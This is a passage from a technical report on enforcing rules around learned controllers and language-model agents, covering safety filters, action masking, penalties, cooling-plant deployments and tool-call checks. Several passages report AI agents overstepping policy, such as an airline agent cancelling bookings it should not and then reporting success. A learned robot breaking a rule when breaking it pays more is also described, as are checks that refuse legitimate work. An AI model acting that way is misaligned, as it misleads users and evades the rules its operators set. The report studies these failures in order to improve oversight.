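| Positive or negative restaurant-site review | 76% | 43% |

No hybrid used more than five rules. In the delinquency survey, a hybrid that paired a single rule with a different model used the rule for 78% of cases with no loss in performance. The rule predicted no delinquency for anyone who did not report a weapon attack by family or friends, friends who hit or threatened people without reason, or friends who broke into vehicles or buildings to steal.

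Beyond a certain point, covering more cases with rules lowers accuracy. In the delinquency survey, accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then fell quickly, while the number of rules rose. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) plots the same kind of curve for other datasets. On census records, two rules for predicting who earned over $50,000 covered 71.6% of people and lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 85.0%. In two other tasks, predicting who would accept a coupon and whom the police would frisk, accuracy fell steadily from the start as coverage rose.

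The arithmetic resembles the performance-difference lemma:

change in accuracy = coverage × (accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the model, both on covered cases)

On the census data, accuracy fell by 0.6 points when rules covered 71.6% of cases, so the rules were about 0.8 points less accurate than the model on those cases. Wang's study of medical fundraising appeals found a much larger loss. A neural network predicted which appeals would fail with 96% accuracy, while a hybrid whose rules covered 82% of appeals reached only 77%, so the rules were about 23 points less accurate on the appeals they covered. Some of this loss arose because the rules made their predictions at launch, using only the information available then, while the network used a week of data on donations and page views.

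Wang used the same test data both to find the highest coverage that didn't reduce accuracy and to report that result, which favours lucky results. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, chose their hybrids on one part of the data and measured them on another. They still reached about 70% coverage without losing accuracy on two of three datasets, both drawn from census surveys. Their software also lets users set a minimum coverage, because they found that rerunning Wang's method with the same settings could produce very different coverage.

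On the third dataset, criminal records from Florida, some hybrids predicted reoffending better than the unreadable model alone. One used three rules, which covered 42.7% of cases, and was 68.1% accurate. Ferry and colleagues found such gains mainly when they learned the rules first and then trained the unreadable model with extra weight on the remaining cases, which differs from adding rules to a finished model.

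### What does not carry over to an agent

In supervised learning, one answer does not affect the next case. If a rule wrongly rejects a loan application, the next applicant is the same as if the rule had approved it. A hybrid of rules and a model therefore can't lose more accuracy than the share of cases its rules cover, even if the rules get all of those cases wrong. But an agent's actions affect what it faces next. When a rule stops a robot at a fire door, the robot is still there on the next step and the rule applies again. The share of steps the rules cover therefore depends on what the rules make the agent do, and the loss in performance can exceed that share because a single bad override can end the game.

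This also means the curve takes more computation to draw. For a hybrid, researchers can calculate the accuracy of any set of rules from one fixed table of cases, but an agent needs new runs for each set. Tappler and colleagues played 250 games for each of about 122 rule sets in the original Pac-Man level, or about 30,000 games per agent, before combining any of them.

The flat part of the curve exists because the search for a hybrid rule set can pick easy cases for the rules and leave the hard ones to the uninterpretable model. But a hospital needs rules at fire doors and near people, whether or not a simple rule does as well there as the learned policy. It could still look for easy states elsewhere, such as long empty corridors where the advantage of "drive straight ahead" is close to zero, and add rules there to make the robot more predictable with little loss of performance.

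## Should the agent be trained with the rules in place?

A robot trained without the rules cannot plan around them. In the earlier fire-door example, waiting two steps at the door lowered the robot's return from 8.1 to 6.56. Suppose a detour would have added only one step, for a return of 7.29. A robot trained with the rule could learn to take the detour, but one trained without the rule keeps heading for the door because it never had to wait there during training.

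Engineers have three options:

- They can add the layer only at deployment.
- They can train the agent with the layer switched on and keep it on afterwards.
- They can train the policy to follow the rules by itself and deploy it without a layer.

Adding the rule-enforcing layer at deployment is the simplest option, and the rules hold from the first day. However, performance may suffer, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The policy may also keep choosing actions the layer forbids. A robot, for example, then speeds up, brakes when the layer intervenes, and speeds up again, a pattern control engineers call chattering.

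### A theorem about training with a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a layer need not reduce performance in the long run. Its layer is a safety filter, which enforces only that the agent never enters a failure state, such as a collision.

The proof uses the largest possible safe set. In each state s of that set, the safe actions, A(s), are those that keep the agent in the set whatever the random outcome. If the policy proposes action a, the filter sends φ(s,a) (phi) to the motors. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

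φ(s,a) is in A(s), for every proposal a

φ(s,a) = a, if a is already in A(s)

The filter φ always sends the robot a safe action and never changes a safe proposal. During training, the filter counts as part of the environment. In state s, the agent proposes action a, the robot carries out φ(s,a), and the agent receives the reward for what the robot did.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three parts:

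- The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges with the filter on.
- If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return possible with the filter, then policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never risks a failure.

Safety follows because the agent starts in the safe set and no action the filter sends can take it out. Convergence follows because, for the learning algorithm, a filtered environment is just another environment with fixed behaviour. The proof of the last part compares two equations for the best achievable value, where s′ is the next state and E means the average over random outcomes:

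With the filter: V(s) = max [r(s,φ(s,a)) + γ·E V(s′)], over all actions a

Safe policies only: V(s) = max [r(s,a) + γ·E V(s′)], over a in A(s)

The filter φ outputs only safe actions and leaves safe actions unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s,a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal. When the policy is deployed with the same filter, the robot acts as it did in training, so the policy earns that value.

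Suppose full speed is unsafe in some state, so the filter replaces it with stopping. Stopping is worth 5.1 and walking pace 7.3. A robot trained with the filter gets only 5.1 when it proposes full speed, so it learns to propose walking pace. If the filter is added only after training, the robot's network still values full speed at 8.1, so the robot would keep proposing it and get 5.1.

But the theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, and a policy that accepts some risk of collision might earn more reward than either.

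### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it earned the most reward by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

They built two imperfect filters. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe. For comparison, they trained agents without a filter using SAC, which reuses stored experience, and CPO, which tries to keep violations within a set limit on average. With SAC, a violation ended the run. They ran each method with five random seeds.

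The agents with the rollout filter committed no violations in either task, even during training. Those with the value filter committed some, but fewer than the agents without a filter. In the Goal task, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster than the others and achieved a significantly higher return. Fast driving near a wall often ends in a crash, so the filter probably prevented many wasted runs.

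These results fit the theorem but cannot confirm its claim about optimality, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. Training also discouraged the unfiltered SAC agents from crashing, since a crash cut off all further reward. The tests do show that an imperfect filter can be used without a visible loss of return.

### Rules that fall outside the theorem

Many practical filters block some safe actions. In the corridor example, a fallback controller that needed one step to react took over at speed 3 whenever fewer than six cells were free, although three would have been enough. If the best safe policy sometimes moves at speed 3 with only three to five free cells, an agent trained with that filter cannot match that policy's return, however long it trains.

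A rule meant to make the robot predictable blocks some safe actions by design. Driving on the left of Corridor B is safe, but the hospital forbids it so that people know where the robot will be. The proof still works if we replace "safe actions" with "permitted actions", provided that the layer always sends a permitted action and never changes a permitted proposal. The proof then shows that training can reach the best return the rules allow, which may be lower than the best safe return.

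In the earlier keep-right example, the rule lowered the return by about 1.1. Driving on the right accounted for 0.1 of this, and hesitating on an unfamiliar side of the corridor accounted for the other 1.0. Training with the rule on could recover the 1.0, because the robot would get practice on that side. The remaining 0.1 is the return given up to make the robot predictable.

Some layers also violate the requirement that the filter stay fixed. A fallback controller that keeps control for five seconds responds differently to the same proposal depending on the timer, so the agent's state description must include the timer. Software that repairs its own rules changes the filter itself. And a perfect filter requires exact knowledge of which outcomes are possible, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say engineers seldom have.

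### Agents that depend on the layer

The theorem does not cover how the robot behaves without the filter. If the filter turns full speed into a stop, proposing full speed has the same result as proposing a stop. So where stopping is best, the robot can keep proposing full speed indefinitely without losing any reward.

Projection onto the nearest permitted action has a similar effect, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. With a limit of 1.4 metres per second, proposals of 1.5 and 3.0 both become 1.4 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show how far each proposal exceeded the limit.

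Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out how often this matters. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. They used SAC and PPO, several kinds of layer and five ways of training, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations. They then tested the agents with the layer on and off, and called an agent dependent if it needed the layer to behave safely and successfully.

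The table shows average success rates for PPO agents trained with one type of layer, which simulated a backup controller to decide whether to intervene. Some agents lost a little reward in training each time the layer overrode them.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
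| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed, so two hospitals could train the same robot in the same way and only one might end up with a dependent policy. A penalty for overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

Agents can also depend on the layer even when their success rate barely changes without it. In 2D docking, with a layer that used a safe set worked out in advance, the unpenalised agents docked in 85% of runs with the layer on and 83% with it off, but this success rate didn't measure whether they obeyed the speed limits on the way. The layer intervened on an average of 242 steps in runs that averaged 349 steps. With it off, the agents broke the limits on 155 steps out of 230. Penalised agents needed only about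 one intervention per run and broke the limits about once without the layer, although they took roughly twice as long to dock.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the layer's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way never docked in the same 2D task, whether the layer was on or off.

They concluded that penalising violations without a layer worked best overall, and that a layer with a penalty was best if training itself had to be safe. However, they judged agents by their performance with the layer off, which matters less to a hospital that intends to keep it on. They also found that PPO benefited more from the layer than SAC did. The docking tasks are weak evidence for this, because their rewards had been designed for PPO, and SAC agents rarely docked under any method.

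### What agents lose if they train without a layer

In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), agents stabilised a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone. They chose both a control command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication but leave less room for error. A layer predicted the next state and switched to a simple backup controller if the prediction crossed a threshold.

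Agents that trained without the layer managed shorter intervals than those that trained with it:

| Task | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The layer seems to have let the agents try long intervals that would otherwise have ended in failure. The comparison removed both the layer and the penalty for overrides, so it cannot separate their effects. In another test, Haroon and colleagues replaced the override with a penalty. Intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the layer, and the rate of hard violations reached 35% on the drone. This suggests that the override itself helped. On a more complex drone, though, a penalty alone did as well as the layer and led to no violations.

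PPO did much worse than the other algorithms here, the opposite of what Hamilton and colleagues found. This may be because the penalty for an override was 100 points in the 2026 study but a thousandth of a point in the docking tasks. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that store past experience learn more easily from rare, large penalties. Neither study supports a general recommendation about which algorithm to use with a layer.

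### Why a forced action teaches the policy nothing

PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm. Its network gives each action a score, l, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b

After the agent takes action a and receives return G, the algorithm changes each score in proportion to G times the gradient of log π(a), which is

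1 − π(a) for the action taken, and −π(b) for every other action b

Suppose the robot has five actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.2. It stops, and G is 1. The update raises the score for stopping by 0.8 and lowers each of the others by 0.2, all multiplied by a small learning rate.

Now suppose a mask forbids two of the other actions. Three remain, each with a probability of one third, so the changes are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The forbidden actions have a gradient of zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) says that the mask becomes part of the learning process.

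At an uncleared fire door, the positive rule masks everything except stopping. The probability of stopping is then 1 whatever the scores are, and

log π(stop) = log 1 = 0

A constant has a gradient of zero, and the formula also gives 1 − 1 = 0. The robot can stop at fire doors a thousand times without learning to do so, a problem Liu also observed. It can still learn from the delay, which lowers the return of its earlier choices and may teach it to take another route.

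Replacing the action instead of masking it doesn't help. Whatever action the policy proposes, the robot stops and gets the same return G. The average change to each score is G times the gradient of the sum of all the action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the average change is zero. Individual updates change the scores at random.

A penalty p for each override breaks the tie, because only a proposal to stop avoids it. The average push on the score for stopping becomes

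p · π(stop) · (1 − π(stop))

When p is 1 and π(stop) is 0.2, this is 0.16, so the policy gradually learns to propose the stop itself. This learning would explain why penalties reduced dependence in the docking tasks.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, using a mask that prevented them from selecting invalid units, and then tested them with and without the mask. With it, the agents scored 40 on every map size. Without it, the same agents averaged 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. Agents trained with penalties instead of a mask scored at most 0.5 on the largest map, so the mask had been essential for learning. But the game mask removes only useless moves, while the hospital's rules often forbid the action that would earn the robot the most reward, so the hospital should not expect training with its rules in place to help as much.

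Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trace this dependence to the network's internal representation. If a mask always removes invalid actions, training never requires the network to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it is not. The researchers also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, then replaced the mask with those predictions. The agent scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the real mask. However, because the predictions come from a neural network, users can no longer count on the agent following the rule.

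Dependence on the layer can matter even if the hospital never switches it off. The earlier detector missed 2% of people, so the speed rule holds only 98% of the time if the policy has never learned to slow down by itself. If penalties taught the policy to slow down for 90% of the people the detector misses, the rule would hold 99.8% of the time. This works only if the policy has another source of information about people, such as the raw camera image, because a policy that relies on the same detector will miss the same people.

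### Training the rules into the policy

Engineers can also do without a layer and make obedience part of the training objective. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, did this for a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. It could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Even successful policies had odd habits, so the researchers wrote three rules, partly to make the robot more predictable:

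- Do not turn back and forth on the spot.
- Do not turn more than 180 degrees in one direction.
- Do not turn when the target is straight ahead and the way is clear.

They wrote each rule as a scenario, a short program that follows events and blocks some actions. One scenario, for example, counts consecutive left turns and blocks the next one after the limit. During training, a blocked action still goes ahead but adds 1 to that rule's cost. The algorithm then looks for a policy that maximises

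reward − Σ λₖ · (costₖ − dₖ)

where dₖ is the number of violations that the engineers will tolerate for rule k. The weight λₖ (lambda) rises while the cost is above dₖ and falls when it is below. This saves engineers from having to guess a fixed penalty. In the researchers' tests, low fixed penalties left many violations and high ones hurt performance. Their version also limits the weights so that the reward always counts for at least half of the objective.

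Without the rules, the three habits occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per run. Training with all three rules almost eliminated them. Training with only the rule against turning back and forth raised the success rate from about 87% to 95% and also made the robot easier to follow.

Corsi and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to train a policy that never breaks a rule, so they allow a limited number of violations of each one. They then checked 60 networks trained with the rules and 60 trained without them, using verification software that searches for any input that would make a network break a rule.

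| Rule | Networks proved to obey it | Networks with a known violation | No answer within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | 38 of 60 | 22 | 0 |
| No turns over 180 degrees | 41 of 60 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 34 of 60 | 9 | 17 |

None of the 60 networks trained without the rules provably obeyed any of them. If a network is proven to obey a rule, users know as much about its choices as if an enforcement layer applied that rule. But training with the rules and no such layer produced a provably obedient network only about 60% of the time, and each check could take up to 36 hours, even for a small network with two layers of 32 units. Engineers would have to repeat the checks after every retraining.

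Penalties can also discourage an action where it is allowed. Networks share parameters between states, so lowering an action's probability in one state often lowers it in others. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of a valid action in a state the agent has not yet visited is at most

exp(−K)/n

where n is the number of actions and K grows as training goes on. With five actions and K at 3, the probability falls from 20% to 1%. A robot that has often lost points for driving through uncleared fire doors may therefore hardly ever try a cleared one.

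### Restraining bolts

Some rules concern a whole sequence of events, such as "reach the market before sunset". *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to train an agent to follow such rules. An authority writes the rules in temporal logic, using its own description of the world, which may differ from the agent's. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks whether the agent has satisfied it. The agent receives extra reward when it satisfies a rule, and learns to conform "as much as possible".

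Rewarding an agent for obeying rules can keep it from finishing its task. Neufeld and colleagues calculated this for their merchant, who earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for selling it, and who must not cut wood. Many rules are satisfied whenever they don't apply, so the merchant earns a bonus, r, on every step without a violation. With γ at 0.9, r must exceed 103.1 to make obeying worth more than cutting the wood. But if r exceeds 60.0, the merchant earns more by staying in a dangerous area and collecting bonuses than by finishing the trip, so no value of r leads the merchant to both obey and finish.

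The normative restraining bolt penalises violations. With a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline, the merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived on time. The researchers set the penalties by trial and error.

An agent trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it when doing so brings more reward than complying. Suppose the hospital robot loses 2 points for driving through an uncleared fire door. Driving through brings 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, and waiting two steps for the door to clear brings 6.56, so the robot waits. If the door takes six steps to clear, waiting brings only 4.3, and a robot that has learned to expect the delay drives through. A nurse who knows the rule would also need to know the penalty, the delay and the value of the delivery to predict what the robot will do.

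### What each option lets a user know

| Option | What a user knows where a rule applies | What may happen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Layer added at deployment | The agent's command obeys the rule, if the layer's information is correct | The old policy continues, but may do badly in unfamiliar states |
| Layer in training and deployment | The same | The policy may change its routes to suit the rules |
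| Layer in training only | Nothing for certain | The policy may depend on the missing layer |
| Rules trained in through costs or penalties | Violations were rare in training or testing | Permitted actions may become rarer too |
| Rules trained in, then verified | This network's choices obey the rule for every input checked | The same |

A hospital that wants staff to rely on the rules should keep the layer on, however it trains the robot. Training with the layer on and a small penalty each time it overrides the robot can recover some performance and make the robot more likely to behave well when the layer's sensors fail.

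Training with the rules in place also changes what the robot does where no rule applies. A robot that has learned to avoid fire doors may start using Corridor C, where staff do not expect it. The fire-door rule still holds, but it applies to fewer of the robot's steps, so knowing it helps people less often. Staff need to know when the hospital has retrained the robot, even if the rules have not changed.

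## How do deployed systems divide control between rules and learning?

The hospital robot is invented, but engineers have used rules to constrain learned controllers in real buildings. The best-documented cases are cooling plants. Even there, evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026).

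### Cooling two commercial sites

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a large building. Usually a fixed program, called the sequence of operations, decides when to switch equipment on and what temperatures to aim for. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google gave this job to a learned agent at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building-management systems.

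The plant had 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The agent had to respect 59 rules about the settings themselves and 24 rules about what the sensors could read afterwards. Every five minutes, it went through four steps:

1. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obeyed the 59 rules.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the sensor readings that would follow from each combination.
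3. The software discarded combinations that seemed likely to push a reading past its limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy forecast, but 5% of the time it tried another promising one to learn more.

For a reading with an upper limit u, the third step kept a combination a only if

μ(a) + σ(a) ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5. If σ is 0.3, the total is 44.8 and the combination stays. If σ is 0.8, the total is 45.3 and the software discards it. A manager could count on the agent to obey the 59 rules about settings, but the other 24 held only as well as the networks predicted. In one of the experiments, the agent kept within the sensor limits about as often as the fixed program did.

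The engineers wrote rules for choosing how many chillers to run and left the other decisions to the networks. The chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing how many to run required looking much further ahead than the other decisions did.

The engineers drew up the constraints with Trane and the facility managers, who had never had to state their limits so exactly. Luo and colleagues found that managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the fixed program took, which the engineers discovered by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The engineers then relaxed the rules with Trane's help.

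The fixed program took over whenever no action was left, so this system had the kind of default that the hospital's doorway rules lacked. The program also took over if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could switch the agent off, and a Trane operator had to switch it back on by hand.

The tests lasted three months at each site, with the agent and the fixed, rule-based program in control on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found that the constrained agent used less energy than the program, by about 9% on the campus and 13% in the other building. Nobody ran the agent without its constraints, so the tests do not show how much more energy it might have saved.

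The researchers also did not measure whether managers could predict the settings. Daily retraining and deliberate experiments would have made predicting them difficult, and even a manager who knew the rules could have misread what the agent did. For example, one rule limited the main water supply to 45°F, but the agent learned to set a chiller to 47°F. This obeyed the rule because the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the main one, so the main supply was at 45°F.

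### Cooling data centres

The project grew out of a system for Google's data centres, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). In 2016, the system began by recommending actions that operators carried out by hand. They found this too much work and asked for automation. Once the system acted directly, operators no longer vetted each action before it took effect, so they had to rely more on limits set in advance.

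In Google's data centres, operators defined the agent's safety constraints. The cloud software checked each action against the operators' list, and the on-site control system checked it again against its own list. Operators could also switch from the agent back to the on-site rules at any time. Google kept the agent within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, the improvement over past energy efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

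*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes it. However, Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to their own.

A data centre in China divided control differently. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past records to set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. They put the temperature limit into the reward instead of a rule layer. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the policy lost points in proportion to

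ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C and 25 is the limit. The formula gives 0.31 at 24 degrees, 0.69 at 25 and 1.31 at 26, so the penalty rises smoothly and nothing in it makes 25 degrees a barrier.

The operator's main safeguard was a rule limiting how many of the room's 11 units the policy could run: 4 at first, then 6, and finally all of them. During the first stage, staff knew that conventional controllers ran the other seven. The policy improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14% to 21% and broke no safety limit in over 2,000 hours. That is a good record, but staff cannot learn from it what the policy would do in conditions that never arose in those hours, as they could from an enforced rule.

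### A simulated power grid

Power networks are further from being controlled by an agent. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expected human operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future, so they organised a contest on a simulated network. Agents kept the electricity flowing by rerouting it or changing how much each plant produced. The rules let an agent reconfigure only one substation per five-minute step and act on the same equipment only once in 15 minutes. Within those limits, it could choose among more than 70,000 separate actions and also adjust production.

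An agent also had to warn a simulated operator between 10 and 60 minutes before failing. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget that refilled at 1.5 units a day, so replacing that unit took 16 hours. The winning agent combined a neural network with simulation to look up to four steps ahead, and raised an alarm only if it found no way to relieve an overloaded line. A fixed rule then kept it from repeating the alarm too soon. It completed 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures.

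Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule that warns the operator if one line is out of service and another is overloaded. They tried it on 24 month-long scenarios that no agent completed. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that searched for corrective actions. When they added a forecast of what would happen if another line failed, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

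The rule is based on the state of the grid, but whether the more capable agent fails also depends on its next actions. A warning rule that works for a simple controller may therefore work less well for a better one. The contest measured the timing of alarms but not whether people trusted them, because no real operators took part.

### Rules on a tool call

Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions that take inputs. For example, an agent might call a payment tool to transfer $100 to Bob. Developers now train these models partly by reinforcement learning. A rule layer can check each call before the tool runs. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues give each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. When the trigger occurs and the condition holds, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action, or ask the model to reconsider.

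Asking a person first works better for tool calls than for robots, because a bank transfer can usually wait for an answer and a robot rolling towards a fire door cannot. Sending the model back to choose again leaves the user least able to predict what will happen.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the relevant fault. In the remaining categories, they flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. In tests on household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task.

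The same language can express traffic rules. Wang and colleagues used it to adjust the motion planner in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. For example, one rule imposed minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking when the vehicle in front was closer than 10 metres. Apollo obeyed the law in every run of all eight test scenarios with hand-written rules, and in five of the eight with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model. One of o1's rules limited speed only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres. The scenarios came from a collection of known violations, so they test whether rules can correct familiar faults and provide little evidence about ordinary driving.

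Later studies tested rules on customer-service agents. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. An agent can therefore cancel a booking it should not and report success. In 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, the database ended up wrong without any error message. The researchers added four checks, each of which compares the requested call with the database, then allows or rejects the call. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and can try something else.

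In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a written policy into such checks. The share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail test. They also tested the checks on banking tasks.

The next table gives the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed.

| Test | Without enforced rules | With enforced rules |
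|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini (Reddy and colleagues) | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, gpt-5.2 (Reddy and colleagues) | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Banking (Yu and colleagues) | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Rules helped in the airline test because a forbidden change to a booking usually made the task fail anyway. Nearly all of the gain for gpt-4o-mini came from one check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so it mostly blocked calls it should have allowed, which the average did not show. The researchers found nearly the same gain when they repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment, but they did not repeat the one with gpt-5.2.

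In the banking test, one rule allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. This was inconvenient, but a customer who knew the rule could have predicted it. The test had only 16 tasks, so the overall drop may be due to chance.

Rules of this kind add little delay. AgentSpec took one to three milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds on average. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that its rules changed the average running time of customer-service agents by less than 7%. Using a second language model to check each call is much slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that does this and found that it lengthened the average run by 74%. When a system asks the user, the delay depends on how quickly the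 user answers.

### Why a named command is easier to govern than an aim

Reddy and colleagues' checks work only for rules that software can evaluate from the requested call and the current records. They can enforce "Do not change the number of passengers" by comparing two numbers, but they cannot enforce "Treat the customer fairly" because no database entry defines what is fair.

Someone who wants to enforce an aim must first translate it into conditions that software can check, and the translation may be poor. Wang and colleagues asked o1 to write a rule from the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results". The resulting rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Their own rule allowed pouring only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet. This is more useful, and users can read the list, but the agent will not water any plant that isn't on it.

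Some rules fall between the two. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, some airline rules depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling, which the software has to extract from the conversation. If the software misreads the reason, it applies the wrong rule, much as the hospital robot does when its detector misses a person.

A rule about a named command can also be ambiguous. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm changes, and Yu and colleagues' figure of 66.3% assumes a strict reading of that clause. Under a looser reading that accepts confirmation for a batch of changes, the same agent broke the policy in 36.8% of calls. A customer who knows only that the agent must ask for confirmation cannot tell how often it will ask.

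Automatic translation can produce nonsensical rules. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, a rule that always gives the same answer is not necessarily correct. Yu and colleagues therefore check whether each rule can work before they enforce it. These checks led them to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. They also replay recorded conversations to find rules that obstruct legitimate work. One rule tested during development would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly.

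Users may also not know all the rules that apply. In *Agentao* (2026), software decides whether to allow each tool call, deny it or ask the user, based on built-in safety checks, restrictions for the current task, rules from the user or the host application, the chosen permission mode and each tool's defaults. Some built-in checks come before ordinary rules, so the agent may still refuse a call that the user has written a rule to allow.

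### Enforced rules and rules a model is asked to follow

The airline agent in Yu and colleagues' test had the policy in its instructions but broke it in 66.3% of its database-changing calls. A model follows written instructions only as well as it was trained to, and the instructions can't stop it from breaking them. Besides correcting individual calls, enforcing the rules reduced the agent's total database changes from 353 to 116.

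*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to help Meta staff interpret experiments that compare two versions of a product. The model decides which analyses to run and in what order, but conventional code calculates every number in the tables and figures. The software rejects the agent's formal reports unless every section is complete and every table and figure comes from one of those calculations. Users therefore know where those numbers come from, but not which analyses the model will choose.

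Whether other instructions are followed depends on the model. The agent has 97 written procedures and loads the ones it considers relevant. If it fails to load one, it does not follow it, and no error message appears. Daley and colleagues also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where no template constrained its replies. A language model that graded the answers found them correct noticeably less often there. Daley and colleagues do not report the size of the drop, and forum questions may differ from those that staff ask the agent directly.

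Leaving choices to the model also has advantages. When a metric behaved strangely, the agent found in ten minutes that the system was counting it twice on certain days. None of its 97 procedures covered this problem, so an agent that could only follow them would not have found it.

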